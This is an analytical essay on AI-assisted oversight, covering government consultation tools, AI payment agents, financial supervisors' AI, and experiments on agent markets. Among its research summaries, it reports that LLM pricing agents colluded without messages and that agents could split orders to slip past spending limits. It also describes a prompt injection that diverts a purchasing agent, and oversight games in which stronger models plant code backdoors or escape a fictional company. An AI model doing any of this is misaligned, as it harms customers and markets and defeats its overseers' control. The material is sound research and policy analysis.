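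For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult's results matched those of at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the two groups' results matched each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because its results could match either group.

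The evaluations also use an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult misses a theme or wrongly adds one. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in an answer and Consult finds only A and B, the score is 0.8.

| Consultation | Consult against reviewers | Reviewers against each other | Answers whose themes a reviewer left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures (Scotland) | 0.76 | Not measured | 60% |
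| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Not reported |
| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | 73% |

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the most thorough test, the benefits test, in which 125 people checked 87,738 answers, typically taking 19 seconds each. The reviewers saw the themes Consult had chosen and corrected them. If two people each correct a quarter of the same list, and not always the same quarter, they will usually differ more from each other than from the original. Officials also revised the themes between the test of the reviewers and the main test of Consult. The scores therefore suggest that Consult is about as good as a person at this task, but they don't show that it is better.

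A similar tool for local councils, PlanAI, cut the analysis of one set of planning responses from 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Some councils that tried it also spent two or three weeks redacting letters, formatting data and correcting the output, according to the housing ministry's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). In Greenwich, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies.

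Consult is still a strong example of AI-assisted comprehension. If AI increased the number of responses to the water review tenfold, sorting them would cost only about £2,400. Officials who once received a contractor's summary can now read the responses behind a figure directly.

### What a count of themes leaves out

The tests showed that Consult could rank common themes reliably, but a rare point may matter more. Suppose 5,000 people comment on a plan to change electricity charges, and one nurse points out that it would penalise patients who run breathing machines at home. Her point would appear in 0.02% of the responses, and when the evaluators of the benefits consultation compared rankings, they left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers.

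Consult was also poor at detecting missing themes. In the Scottish test, it used the label "Other" 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025, *Consult Evaluation*). Some of the reviewers' "Other" labels were mistakes or marked answers that were merely negative. Officials later found that most of the missing points had been on a longer list of themes before they and the tool shortened it. Results were better in the benefits evaluation, where reviewers found no suitable theme for only 4.5% of answers.

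Coordinated campaigns are a problem for any count. Officials can spot 1,500 copies of one letter, but AI can write 1,500 different letters that make the same point. If those letters all mention traffic, officials can't tell from a count whether they came from 1,500 worried neighbours or one determined person. Consult and the reviewers at first agreed poorly on form-based campaign responses to the benefits consultation, with scores of about 0.42 and 0.46, but two reviewers agreed only slightly better with each other. The score rose to about 0.86 in a second round.

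Officials who read the answers also learn things they weren't looking for. The Scottish reviewers read every answer and split one theme about all legally protected groups into separate themes, because they knew which decisions depended on the difference. They said Consult left them more time to think about what the answers meant, but they also wanted to stop checking every answer. In the water review, 22 hours would be enough to check only about 4,200 answers at 19 seconds each, or 8% of the total. The review team did read the responses from organisations in detail, which is a sensible way to catch specialist points but wouldn't catch the nurse's point.

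### When AI writes, sorts and replies

Suppose a developer wants to build 160 homes and a council receives 1,600 objections, most of them written with AI. The council's AI sorts them into 12 themes and shows the planning officer ten examples of each, the number the Scottish officials eventually received, so she reads 120 objections. Another AI finds the relevant policies and drafts a report and a reply, and she signs both.

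The officer can explain that traffic was the most common concern and that the highways department considered the extra traffic acceptable. But she doesn't know that the developer counted cars during the school holidays, a fact that might have changed her decision. One objector pointed this out in a letter. If the AI had chosen example letters at random, she would have had less than a one in ten chance of seeing that one, and an AI that looks for typical examples is even less likely to show it to her.

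She also can no longer take a four-page letter as a sign that someone cared enough to spend an evening on it, as officials once could. An objector may now need to write only one sentence for an AI to produce four pages, which the council's AI turns back into one sentence. The objector's AI can then answer the council's reply. The ICO suggests that public bodies use AI to help draft responses, but it also warns that requesters who use AI to read and answer correspondence can produce long, complicated emails.

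The officer could solve part of this by asking the same AI for every factual claim that contradicts the application, with the evidence for it, and reading perhaps 30 claims. The error about school holidays would probably be among them. The council could also ask objectors to state on a form which fact is wrong and how they know. Peters reports that councils are considering word limits and asking residents to explain their concerns aloud. Word limits make letters quicker to read, but in a conversation the official can ask what the resident really wants.

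How much of this happens will depend on the time available. The British government is testing an AI tool for routine planning applications, such as house extensions. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) promises that an officer will always take part in the decision, and sets a long-term goal of processing routine cases almost instantly. A quick check may be enough for a conservatory that breaks no rule and bothers no neighbour. But an officer can't weigh the objections to a disputed application that quickly, so a near-instant approval from her would mean little. If officers also lose skill through lack of practice, as in Gan and Gan's model, oversight "becomes a signature", as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* puts it.

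Councils could measure this with random checks like those Reid and colleagues propose. The checker would ask the officer what the strongest objection was, why it failed and what would have changed the outcome, the last of which Michigan's staff would have struggled to answer.

### Whether machines invite more rules

Kulveit and colleagues fear law that only machines can follow. This might come about because legislators may have less reason to keep laws short if software can apply any number of exceptions. Tax law offers some support for this. The legal scholar Lawrence Zelenak argued in *Complex Tax Legislation in the TurboTax Era* (2010) that Congress had once hesitated to impose calculations that ordinary taxpayers couldn't do by hand, and that tax software had weakened this restraint. For example, a family can now lose part of a tax credit because of a formula that it never sees.

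However, tax law was growing long before households had computers, and legislators can still simplify it. In 2017, when most Americans already filed using software, Congress nearly doubled the standard deduction, a fixed sum that people can subtract from their income instead of listing expenses. The share of taxpayers who listed expenses fell from about 30% to about 10%.

Automation has sometimes discouraged officials from making exceptions in benefits systems. Britain's Universal Credit calculates each month's payment from wages that employers report electronically. Some people whose payday fell near the end of the month received two wage payments in one assessment period and none in the next, so their benefits swung up and down. The government refused to make an exception for them, partly because that would have meant changing its automated system. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that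 the refusal was irrational. Australia's Robodebt scheme also made fewer distinctions than the law required.

Those programs needed programmers to add each exception, but a language model can apply a new one from a written instruction. That could make benefits fairer to people with irregular lives, but it would also remove a reason to keep the rules few enough to read. Researchers could separate the effect of automation from the general tendency of laws to get longer by comparing how fast rules grow in areas that governments automate early with how fast they grow in areas automated late.

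## Payments by AI agents and the supervisors' own AI tools

Payments should be an easy case for AI-assisted comprehension. Each one has a payer, a payee, an amount and a time, which can be found without interpreting a long document. Card companies were also using machines to screen payments long before chatbots existed. AI agents have started to make payments, in small numbers so far, and supervisors have started building their own AI tools.

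### One purchase in three layers

Suppose the retailer tells an agent to keep its stores supplied with cardboard boxes for no more than $2,000 a month. On Tuesday the agent buys 400 boxes for $380 from a supplier the retailer has never used. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide such a purchase into three layers. They present this division as a design goal, since many payment systems don't yet work this way.

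In the first layer, the agent works out what to buy. It estimates how many boxes the stores will need, compares suppliers and perhaps bargains with their agents. It then produces a short instruction to pay the chosen supplier $380 for 400 boxes. The reason for the choice arises in this layer, for example that the usual supplier couldn't deliver before Friday.

In the second layer, software with fixed rules decides whether the purchase may go ahead. The agent presents a mandate, a digitally signed permission that states whom the agent acts for, what it may buy and how much it may spend. Other checks screen for fraud and sanctioned payees. If the purchase breaks a rule, the software rejects it or sends it back to the agent for revision.

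In the third layer, a bank or card network moves the money exactly as instructed, and the payment becomes legally final.

| Layer | What the record can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intent | The suppliers the agent compared and the reasons it gave, if someone keeps its logs | Whether those reasons really produced the choice |
| Authorising | The mandate, the agent's identity and the checks the purchase passed | Why the agent chose this supplier |
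| Settling | Who paid whom, how much and when | The reason, and often the fact that an agent chose |

The first layer doesn't pass the agent's reason for a payment to the second, because the authorising software needs only the instruction and the mandate. An investigator can't reliably recover that reason by running the agent again, since a language model can answer the same request differently each time.

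A human buyer's reasons don't reach the bank either, but an investigator can ask the buyer for them. When an agent makes the purchase, the investigator could read its log, which might be better evidence than a buyer's memory because it was written at the time. The retailer could store that log under the same reference number as the mandate, which would cost little. Davidovic and Tourpe want policymakers to require activity logs and audit trails, among other measures.

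Sending rejected purchases back to the agent can also lead it to split them into smaller ones. If the mandate allows $500 per purchase and the agent tries to buy $900 worth of boxes, it may then submit two $450 orders instead. Anyone who reads only the authorisation records will see two permitted purchases.

### How much agents pay

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors in October that agent payments would remain "very small" compared with the rest of its business through 2027. In July, Mastercard cited research that put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. A person probably completed the checkout for some of those purchases,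 since Breeden noted in June that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations.

More detailed figures exist for x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things on the web. A program requests data from a server, the server returns a price, and the program sends a signed payment in digital dollars. The payments go through public blockchains, so anyone can count them, but the counts are very hard to interpret.

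The largest figure comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which covers payments on five blockchains in August. About 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves funds between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted every payment that used x402's signing method, which other services also use.

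Two loops of repeated payments made up 83% of the tiny payments that look like agents' work. In one, a single wallet paid about 0.7 cents to the same address roughly three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent each to a few dozen others, for a total of about $57,000. Bitquery can't tell whether any AI was involved.

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) started from a narrower count of $52.7 million since May 2025, which includes only payments through known x402 processors. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total by about half. He estimated that agents made 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining payments by value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million over roughly sixteen months. His tests treat a payer who always pays the same price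 as an ordinary script, so they miss any agent that buys one thing repeatedly.

The data firm Artemis provides a third set of figures. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* (2026) reports that monthly x402 payments fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon real or gamed* (2026) reports that Artemis classed an average of 64% of x402 transactions as artificial between November and February, and 90% on one day. Forkast puts the share at about half, and describes traders who buy from themselves or send the seller's money back to the buyer. Artemis doesn't publish its full detection rules because projects could use them to avoid detection, which is already a small problem of strategic complexity.

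| Count | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Bitquery, all payments signed the same way | August 2026 | $2.59 billion |
| Artemis, x402 payments | May 2026 | $1.19 million |
| Hodge, payments by likely agents | A typical month of 2026 | $5,000 to $11,000 |

These records are complete, exact and open to everyone, yet specialists still can't establish how much of the traffic comes from agents, because the ledger has no field for who or what decided to pay. Complexity isn't the cause, since most of the payments are as simple as payments can be. A compulsory register of agents would supply much of the missing information, while analysts with a more powerful tool could only guess at it.

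### What card-fraud detection can and can't show

Davidovic and Tourpe trace automated screening back to the 1980s, when American Express built a program that applied experts' if-then rules to credit decisions. Fraudsters changed their methods faster than people could update the rules. In the 1990s, card companies turned to neural networks that learned from past transactions, and today's systems score a payment in milliseconds before approving it.

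According to the European Central Bank's reports, card fraud took 0.040% of the value of card payments in 2010, 0.041% in 2016, 0.036% in 2019 and 0.028% in 2021. Over those eleven years, card spending grew from about €3.2 trillion to €5.4 trillion. A later report with the European Banking Authority, on a slightly different basis, put the share at 0.031% in the first half of 2023. Machines have examined nearly every payment for decades, at high speed and in growing volume, and fraud has stayed at around one euro in 3,000.

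Measures other than screening also helped limit fraud. Chips made cards harder to copy, and around 2020 European banks began asking for a second proof of identity for most online purchases. American banks had similar screening software, but their debit card fraud losses roughly doubled as a share of spending between 2011 and 2021, to nearly 0.18%, according to Federal Reserve surveys.

Fraud detection also suits software unusually well. Cardholders notice payments they didn't make and complain within weeks, which gives the software millions of correctly labelled examples a year. Most payments have little to do with each other, so the exponent *k* in the coverage model is close to 1. When the software wrongly declines a card, the customer is inconvenienced but can call the bank to correct the error.

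A supervisor trying to tell whether a market is becoming fragile has almost none of this. Crises are rare and differ from each other, and people may still disagree about their causes years later, as they do about the Flash Crash. Customers don't report that their agents have started behaving like everyone else's. Even successful fraud screening provides more control than comprehension.

Agents may make fraud harder to recognise. Thirty purchases in a minute at four in the morning look suspicious from a person but could be normal for an agent. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that fraud models based on human habits will stop working for such payments. Hodge adds that agents' payments are too small to trigger limits on value and too numerous for limits on frequency to work. However, his employer sells compliance software and would benefit if banks had to replace theirs.

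The labels also become less reliable. Suppose hidden text on a web page tricks the box-buying agent into paying a fake supplier $380. The agent used valid credentials and stayed within its mandate. The retailer may call this fraud and the bank may call it carelessness, and Davidovic and Tourpe note that existing rules make it hard to separate the two when an agent misdirects money.

### Whether the existing rules are enough

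Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She considered it unrealistic to rely on a person being involved in everything agents do. She thought regulators and industry had to settle, among other questions, how users can safely consent to many payments at once and who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The British Treasury was planning to consult on how payment rules should adapt.

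The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, is more confident in its existing rules. It doesn't plan extra regulations for AI because it thinks these rules deal with many of the risks and leave firms room to adapt. Its Mills Review found the framework sound overall, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), though the law firm wonders what will happen when the human in the loop disappears. Freshfields (2026), another law firm, notes the review's prediction that pressure will grow on several sets of rules, including those that make senior managers answerable for their firms' conduct. In November the FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers.

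Ordinary payment law gives the FCA's position some support. Davidovic and Tourpe worry that most systems require a payment to be traceable to an instruction, and the retailer never told anyone to pay this supplier $380. But British law already allows a customer to consent to a series of payments. With a direct debit, an electricity company can collect a different sum each month without asking. If a seller collects far more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can usually reclaim the money within eight weeks.

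Such rules determine who pays for a mistake without requiring anyone to understand it. If the company that runs the agent bears the loss, it also has a reason to check its agents more carefully, as in Catalini and colleagues' model. The rules need some adjustment, though. The eight-week refund applies when the seller requests the money, but an agent may count as the buyer. It is also hard to say what someone should reasonably expect after telling an agent to "refresh my wardrobe", one of Breeden's examples.

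Liability works less well when no single payment is wrong. Suppose the agents of many large companies discover that they can earn a little more interest by paying suppliers at four o'clock. Banks that expected money in the morning run short, so they delay their own payments, and the shortage spreads. Davidovic and Tourpe warn of this kind of congestion. Every agent has kept to its mandate, so there is nobody to sue. A senior manager whose bank runs short is still responsible for having enough cash, but can't see the companies' agents.

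Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, accepted in a June speech that "legislation will never keep up" (PYMNTS, *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law*, 2026). The text of the speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), also calls for more attention to risks across the whole system. By October he was warning that the pace of AI had magnified volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026).

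His answer is to supervise faster with AI's help. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (2026) describes his October plan for AI agents to help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists make the difficult judgments. The FCA wants to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its work and intervenes sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. The case for keeping the old rules therefore depends partly on how well these tools work. If they work poorly, the FCA will know too little about where to apply its flexible rules.

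### What the supervisors' tools have achieved

Firms probably adopt AI faster than their supervisors do, but surveys don't allow an exact comparison. The finding that 52% of financial firms use AI agents comes from a University of Cambridge survey. An earlier Cambridge survey, the *State of SupTech Report 2023*, found that 59% of financial authorities had at least one application of supervisory technology, or "suptech". That term covers any modern software for supervision, including a program that checks whether banks have filled in their forms correctly, so the higher figure doesn't show that supervisors are ahead in adopting AI. Both figures also count an institution with one small tool the same as one that has reorganised its work around AI.

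Much of the supervisors' AI software helps them read documents. At the European Central Bank, for example, a system called Athena searches and compares supervisory documents, and another, Heimdall, reads the questionnaires that candidates for bank boards must complete. These tools could save a lot of time, but reading faster may not be enough for supervisors to know what the banks will do next.

Some tools have had measurable effects. In *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision*, Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik studied software used by Brazil's central bank. When the software led supervisors to question a bank, the bank revealed inconsistencies in how it had reported the risk of its loans, and then lent less to weaker borrowers. This is good evidence that supervisors can use software to find what banks had left out, though in this case the central bank already had detailed records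 of individual loans and the power to make banks answer.

In another test, Project Hertha (2025), the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, examined whether payment-system data can reveal crime that individual banks miss. A thief can split money among five banks so that each bank sees one harmless-looking transfer and only the payment system has a record of all five. The project generated artificial records of about 300 million payments with criminal networks hidden among them. Banks that could use analysis from the payment system as well as their own found 12% more of the criminal accounts. For types of crime they hadn't seen before, the improvement was 26%.

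The gain is modest, and real criminals would respond to the new analysis, unlike the simulated ones. Still, Hertha reduced interactional opacity by combining records, much as trade repositories were supposed to do for derivatives. Neither Hertha nor the Brazilian study tested whether supervisors could explain an event better or sooner. A supervisor could test that by asking two teams to find the cause of the same past bank failure, giving only one of them the AI tools, and timing both.

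### Supervision at machine speed

Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue that AI could shorten a financial crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, because each firm could use it to decide almost at once whether to keep lending or pull out. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024) and related work, they propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of banks and funds. The authority's AI could query each firm's AI about how it would react if, say, government bonds fell 5%, and combine the answers. They also propose emergency lending that starts automatically under preset conditions, since a committee might not meet in time.

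Before a crisis, officials would understand the questions they had asked, the combined answers and the conditions for lending. Once a crisis began, they would probably learn what their own system had done only after it had acted. The firms' answers may also be unreliable. A fund has little reason to reveal that it would be the first to sell, and its AI may behave differently when real money is at stake. If firms can predict the lending, they may take bigger risks or even help create the conditions that trigger it, as Chinese investors helped trigger the 2016 circuit breaker.

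Breeden wants AI to transform how central banks monitor and respond to risk. She suggests that agents could combine many kinds of data into scenarios of what might go wrong, possibly with a "digital twin", a simulation of the financial system and the dealings among its members. She cites *Cybernetic Financial Stability Monitoring* by Michael Hsu, who until 2025 led the American agency that supervises national banks.

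Of these proposals, the digital twin could add the most to comprehension, because it lets people test what would have changed an outcome. An official could rerun the four o'clock payment shortage with half the companies paying at noon, or with one large bank holding more cash, and see whether the shortage still spreads. But the results would describe the simulation, which may resemble the real system only in ordinary times. Central banks could check the resemblance by having the twin forecast events such as next month's payment delays and comparing the forecasts with what happens. They can't check its crisis forecasts this way until some crises have occurred. The Bank of England is already working with the BIS and the German central bank to test, in simulated markets, which features of agents make them act alike.

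*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes oversight in tiers. AI overseers would monitor the agents' transactions continuously and could flag or halt suspicious ones, while harder cases would go to human experts. If a market has ten million deals a day and one in 100,000 reaches a person, the experts get 100 cases a day. They can understand those cases well and set precedents for the AI overseers to follow. But they would know the other deals mainly through statistics, and might never see a harmful pattern made up of deals that each look normal. The experts should therefore spend some of their time reviewing unflagged groups of connected deals.

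Halting a payment can do damage too. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that a payment waiting for human approval may leave someone else short of cash, and that attackers could trigger a badly designed kill switch. They recommend spreading the power to stop payments across several institutions, with milder steps available before a full shutdown. For instance, a card network could halve a misbehaving agent's spending limit while the agent's owner investigates.

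All of these schemes would work better if supervisors could tell agents apart. Visa and Mastercard are building "know your agent" systems that register agents and check their digital signatures. Regulators could require each identity to be traceable to a legally responsible company or person. Hodge reports that people can already register an agent as theirs on public blockchains, but that registration is voluntary and most don't do it.

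An agent's identity shows who it pays for and, if the register includes it, which model it runs on. If agents for forty retailers stopped buying boxes on the same morning, a supervisor could learn within minutes that thirty-eight of them used the same model. That would be a strong clue, and more than supervisors had about Lehman's trading partners in 2008. To find out why the agents had stopped buying, the supervisor would still need their logs, which the retailers may not have kept.

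## Experiments on agent markets and on AI-assisted oversight

Researchers who simulate a market have all the agents' logs, know what every customer wanted and can rerun the simulation with one thing changed. People supervising a real market may lack these advantages, so if the researchers still struggle to explain what a group of agents did, the supervisors will probably do worse.

### Shopping agents that take the first offer

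*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft. Each customer has an agent that searches for a restaurant, questions the restaurants' agents and pays for a meal. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Another version has contractors instead of restaurants.

An agent's score is the value of the meal to its customer minus the price. Suppose a customer wants flautas, which usually cost $11, and live music. A meal that meets both wishes is worth $22 to her, and any other meal is worth nothing. Her agent scores $12 if it pays $10 at a restaurant that offers both, and -$10 if it pays the same at a restaurant without music.

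When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total score. With an ordinary search, longer lists of results made the agents choose worse. Going from three results to 100 cut the total score by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. They hardly ever chose the third. Restaurants in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cooking better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this tendency also explains some of the harm from longer lists, because a poor match is more likely to answer first when the list is longer.

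An auditor who read only the receipts could miss the agents' habit of accepting the first offer, since many of the orders would look reasonable. She would have to compare the orders with the offers that the agents ignored. But once someone has found the habit, it explains a lot about the whole market, so the market isn't much harder to understand than the individual agents. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may wait for a second offer.

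Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used real people's preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude about their taste for about five minutes and sent an agent to trade for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's bargaining more than the instructions did, so a manager who checks only the instructions she gave her agent would miss the larger influence.

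### Prices that rise without a message

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, wrote down its plans and chose a new price. The agents couldn't message each other, and nobody told them that the competitor was an AI. The researchers instructed them to seek the highest long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

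If a unit costs $1 to make, competition in this market should lead to a price of about $1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about $1.92. Fish and colleagues ran the main experiment 42 times with GPT-4, using two versions of the instructions. One mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, and the other repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profit. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the second, sometimes above the monopolist's.

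The agents' prices followed a pattern of reward and punishment. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut too, and the effect faded over several rounds. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about $34 a round if both charge $1.90. A firm that cuts its price to $1.60 earns $40 and leaves its competitor with $18. But if the competitor responds and both prices fall to $1.47, each earns only $22. An agent that expects this response has a good reason to keep its price high.

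Competition authorities usually look for evidence of an agreement, such as emails or a meeting. With these pricing agents, the only evidence is the prices, which a shop has to show its customers anyway. Testing each agent alone wouldn't help, because the problem is how they respond to each other, an example of interactional opacity. High prices don't prove collusion either, since costs may have risen. An investigator would need to estimate the competitive price, which takes data on costs and demand, or find out how the agents respond when one cuts its price.

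The agents' written plans contain only a little evidence. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and most of those recommended avoiding one, as a cautious shopkeeper might also do.

Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected prices. They went back to early rounds of each run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war and let the agent choose again. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Finding out whether an agent's written plans affect its prices is comprehension in the full sense. People can't run such a test on a human manager because they can't reset the manager's memory. A regulator could ask firms for working copies of their pricing agents and run similar tests, but it would also need a realistic copy of the market.

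Fish and colleagues found similar collusion with GPT-5.2, a newer model, and when the firms used different pricing algorithms. They also cite a law firm's advice that companies should not publish anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat it as a signal to competitors. This gives companies a legal reason to keep the algorithms secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to test them.

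Trading algorithms can similarly learn to hold back. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated traders who each have some information about a share's value. Buying a lot at once moves the price and reveals that information, so the traders earn more as a group if each buys cautiously. The traders used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action earns. Without communicating, they learned to trade cautiously and made higher profits than they would have under competition.

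Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading algorithms can earn high profits without exchanging messages. In some markets, the algorithms learned to punish a trader who bought too much. In noisier markets, they all mistakenly gave up on bold trades after a few unlucky losses. A supervisor would see high profits and no messages in both cases, but would need different remedies. Making it harder for traders to detect each other's moves might stop the punishment, but would not correct the shared mistake.

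Collusion can also involve firms that don't compete with each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a finding by Affonso that shopping platforms and sellers can each learn strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI agents. These strategies complement each other even though nobody agreed to coordinate. An investigator who compared only rival sellers would miss this.

### Runs and herds

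Agents can also hurt themselves by acting together. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulates investors who must decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. If too many leave, the fund can fail even though its investments are sound, so each investor has to guess what the others will do.

Q-learning investors all left the fund, even when it was strong enough to survive. Suppose leaving always pays $60, while staying pays $100 nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, for an average of $90. An algorithm that happens to get nothing from staying early on will lower its estimate of what staying is worth. If the estimate drops below $60, the algorithm will leave from then on, so it will get no new results from staying that could correct the estimate.

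Investors run by language models never left a strong fund. When the fund was in middling condition, some stayed and others left, although they were identical and had the same instructions. In that range, economic theory allows for either everyone staying or everyone leaving, and the models had no reason to expect one outcome over the other. Giving each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund made their expectations more alike, and they then tended to act together.

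These results complicate the use of a register of agents. If 38 of 40 retailers use the same model, a supervisor may expect the 38 to act alike, but agents running the same model can make different choices. To find out why the investors had split, Anand and colleagues used another language model to read the investors' written reasoning and record what each expected the others to do. This AI-assisted comprehension of a group seems to have worked well, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced a decision.

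The type of agent matters in other simulations too. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading agent and tested them on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Agents that followed the crowd caused the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while agents trained to manipulate the market caused the fewest and longest. A supervisor who only counted these periods would wrongly worry more about the crowd-followers than the manipulators. Zheng recommends rules for particular kinds of behaviour rather than one limit on price swings for everyone.

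In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the central banks are jointly testing what makes agents act alike by comparing simulated fund managers that follow fixed rules with ones that use language models. The project was still under way in June 2026, so the answer is not yet known. Breeden suggested that it could also test remedies, such as giving trading agents public goals alongside their private ones. Language models don't always herd. In versions of classic herding experiments, they relied more on their own information than people had.

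### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

If people rely on AI to watch other AI, the overseer may be the less capable of the two. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by having language models play four games in which one side tries to get past the other. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. An overseer with the same rating as its opponent should win half the time, one rated 200 points lower should win 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower 9%.

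Each model also had a rating for general ability, based on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models' answers. Engels and colleagues fitted lines showing how much better a model gets at each role as its general ability rises. They expect such a line to be flat for models too weak to play at all, then to rise, and to flatten again once a model plays perfectly. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system were 400 points ahead in general ability.

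| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Join other villagers in finding a secret killer | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% | Overseer |

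Debate looks much safer than the others, but at this gap the judge is barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

The estimates already assume that people use intermediate overseers where this helps. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Each step is easier than having the trusted model check the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed. Four steps that each work 80% of the time all succeed only 41% of the time.

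The results differ by task partly because greater ability helps the two sides unequally. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the code game, ability helped the attacker more, but only because stronger models were better at writing faults that worked, not because those faults were harder to spot. Among the models that played, even the strongest attackers won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate assumes that the fitted lines continue straight.

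These games are a fair test of the worst case, in which an AI tries to deceive its overseer. They provide less evidence about an honest purchasing agent whose deals are hard to follow. The models were also role-playing, because the researchers told them to act maliciously.

Debate has helped human judges in a more favourable setting. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about a story they hadn't read, while two AI debaters who had read it argued for different answers and quoted from it. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The debaters couldn't invent quotations without being caught. A market regulator would have that advantage only with reliable records.

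### AI judges and shared mistakes

Supervisors need an analyst that can pick out what matters from a mass of records, and AI is still unreliable at this. Epoch AI has been testing models on its own staff's work. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65% on a scoring guide based on the standards for human work.

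By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) concluded that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. If the retailer's managers asked such a model to choose between its own explanation of the packaging bill and an accountant's, it might choose its own even if the accountant's were better. These weaknesses may not last, because the best score rose 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

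Using several AI judges may not solve the problem if they share blind spots. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems' errors may be more alike than those of human researchers because the systems share an underlying model, data and training. The paper is about AI that does safety research, but much of its argument applies to any AI analyst. Training rewards a model for work that people approve of, so where people's judgement is poor, the errors that remain are the ones they are least likely to notice.

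A set of reports can also mislead even when each one is correct. Suppose ten AI analysts each report a 90% chance that a market is stable. Ten reports are far more reassuring than one if the analysts' doubts are unrelated, but the other nine add almost nothing to the first if all the doubts come from the same assumption, such as that suppliers report their costs honestly. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to misjudge this more often as AI produces more research, because people will have more hidden connections to notice.

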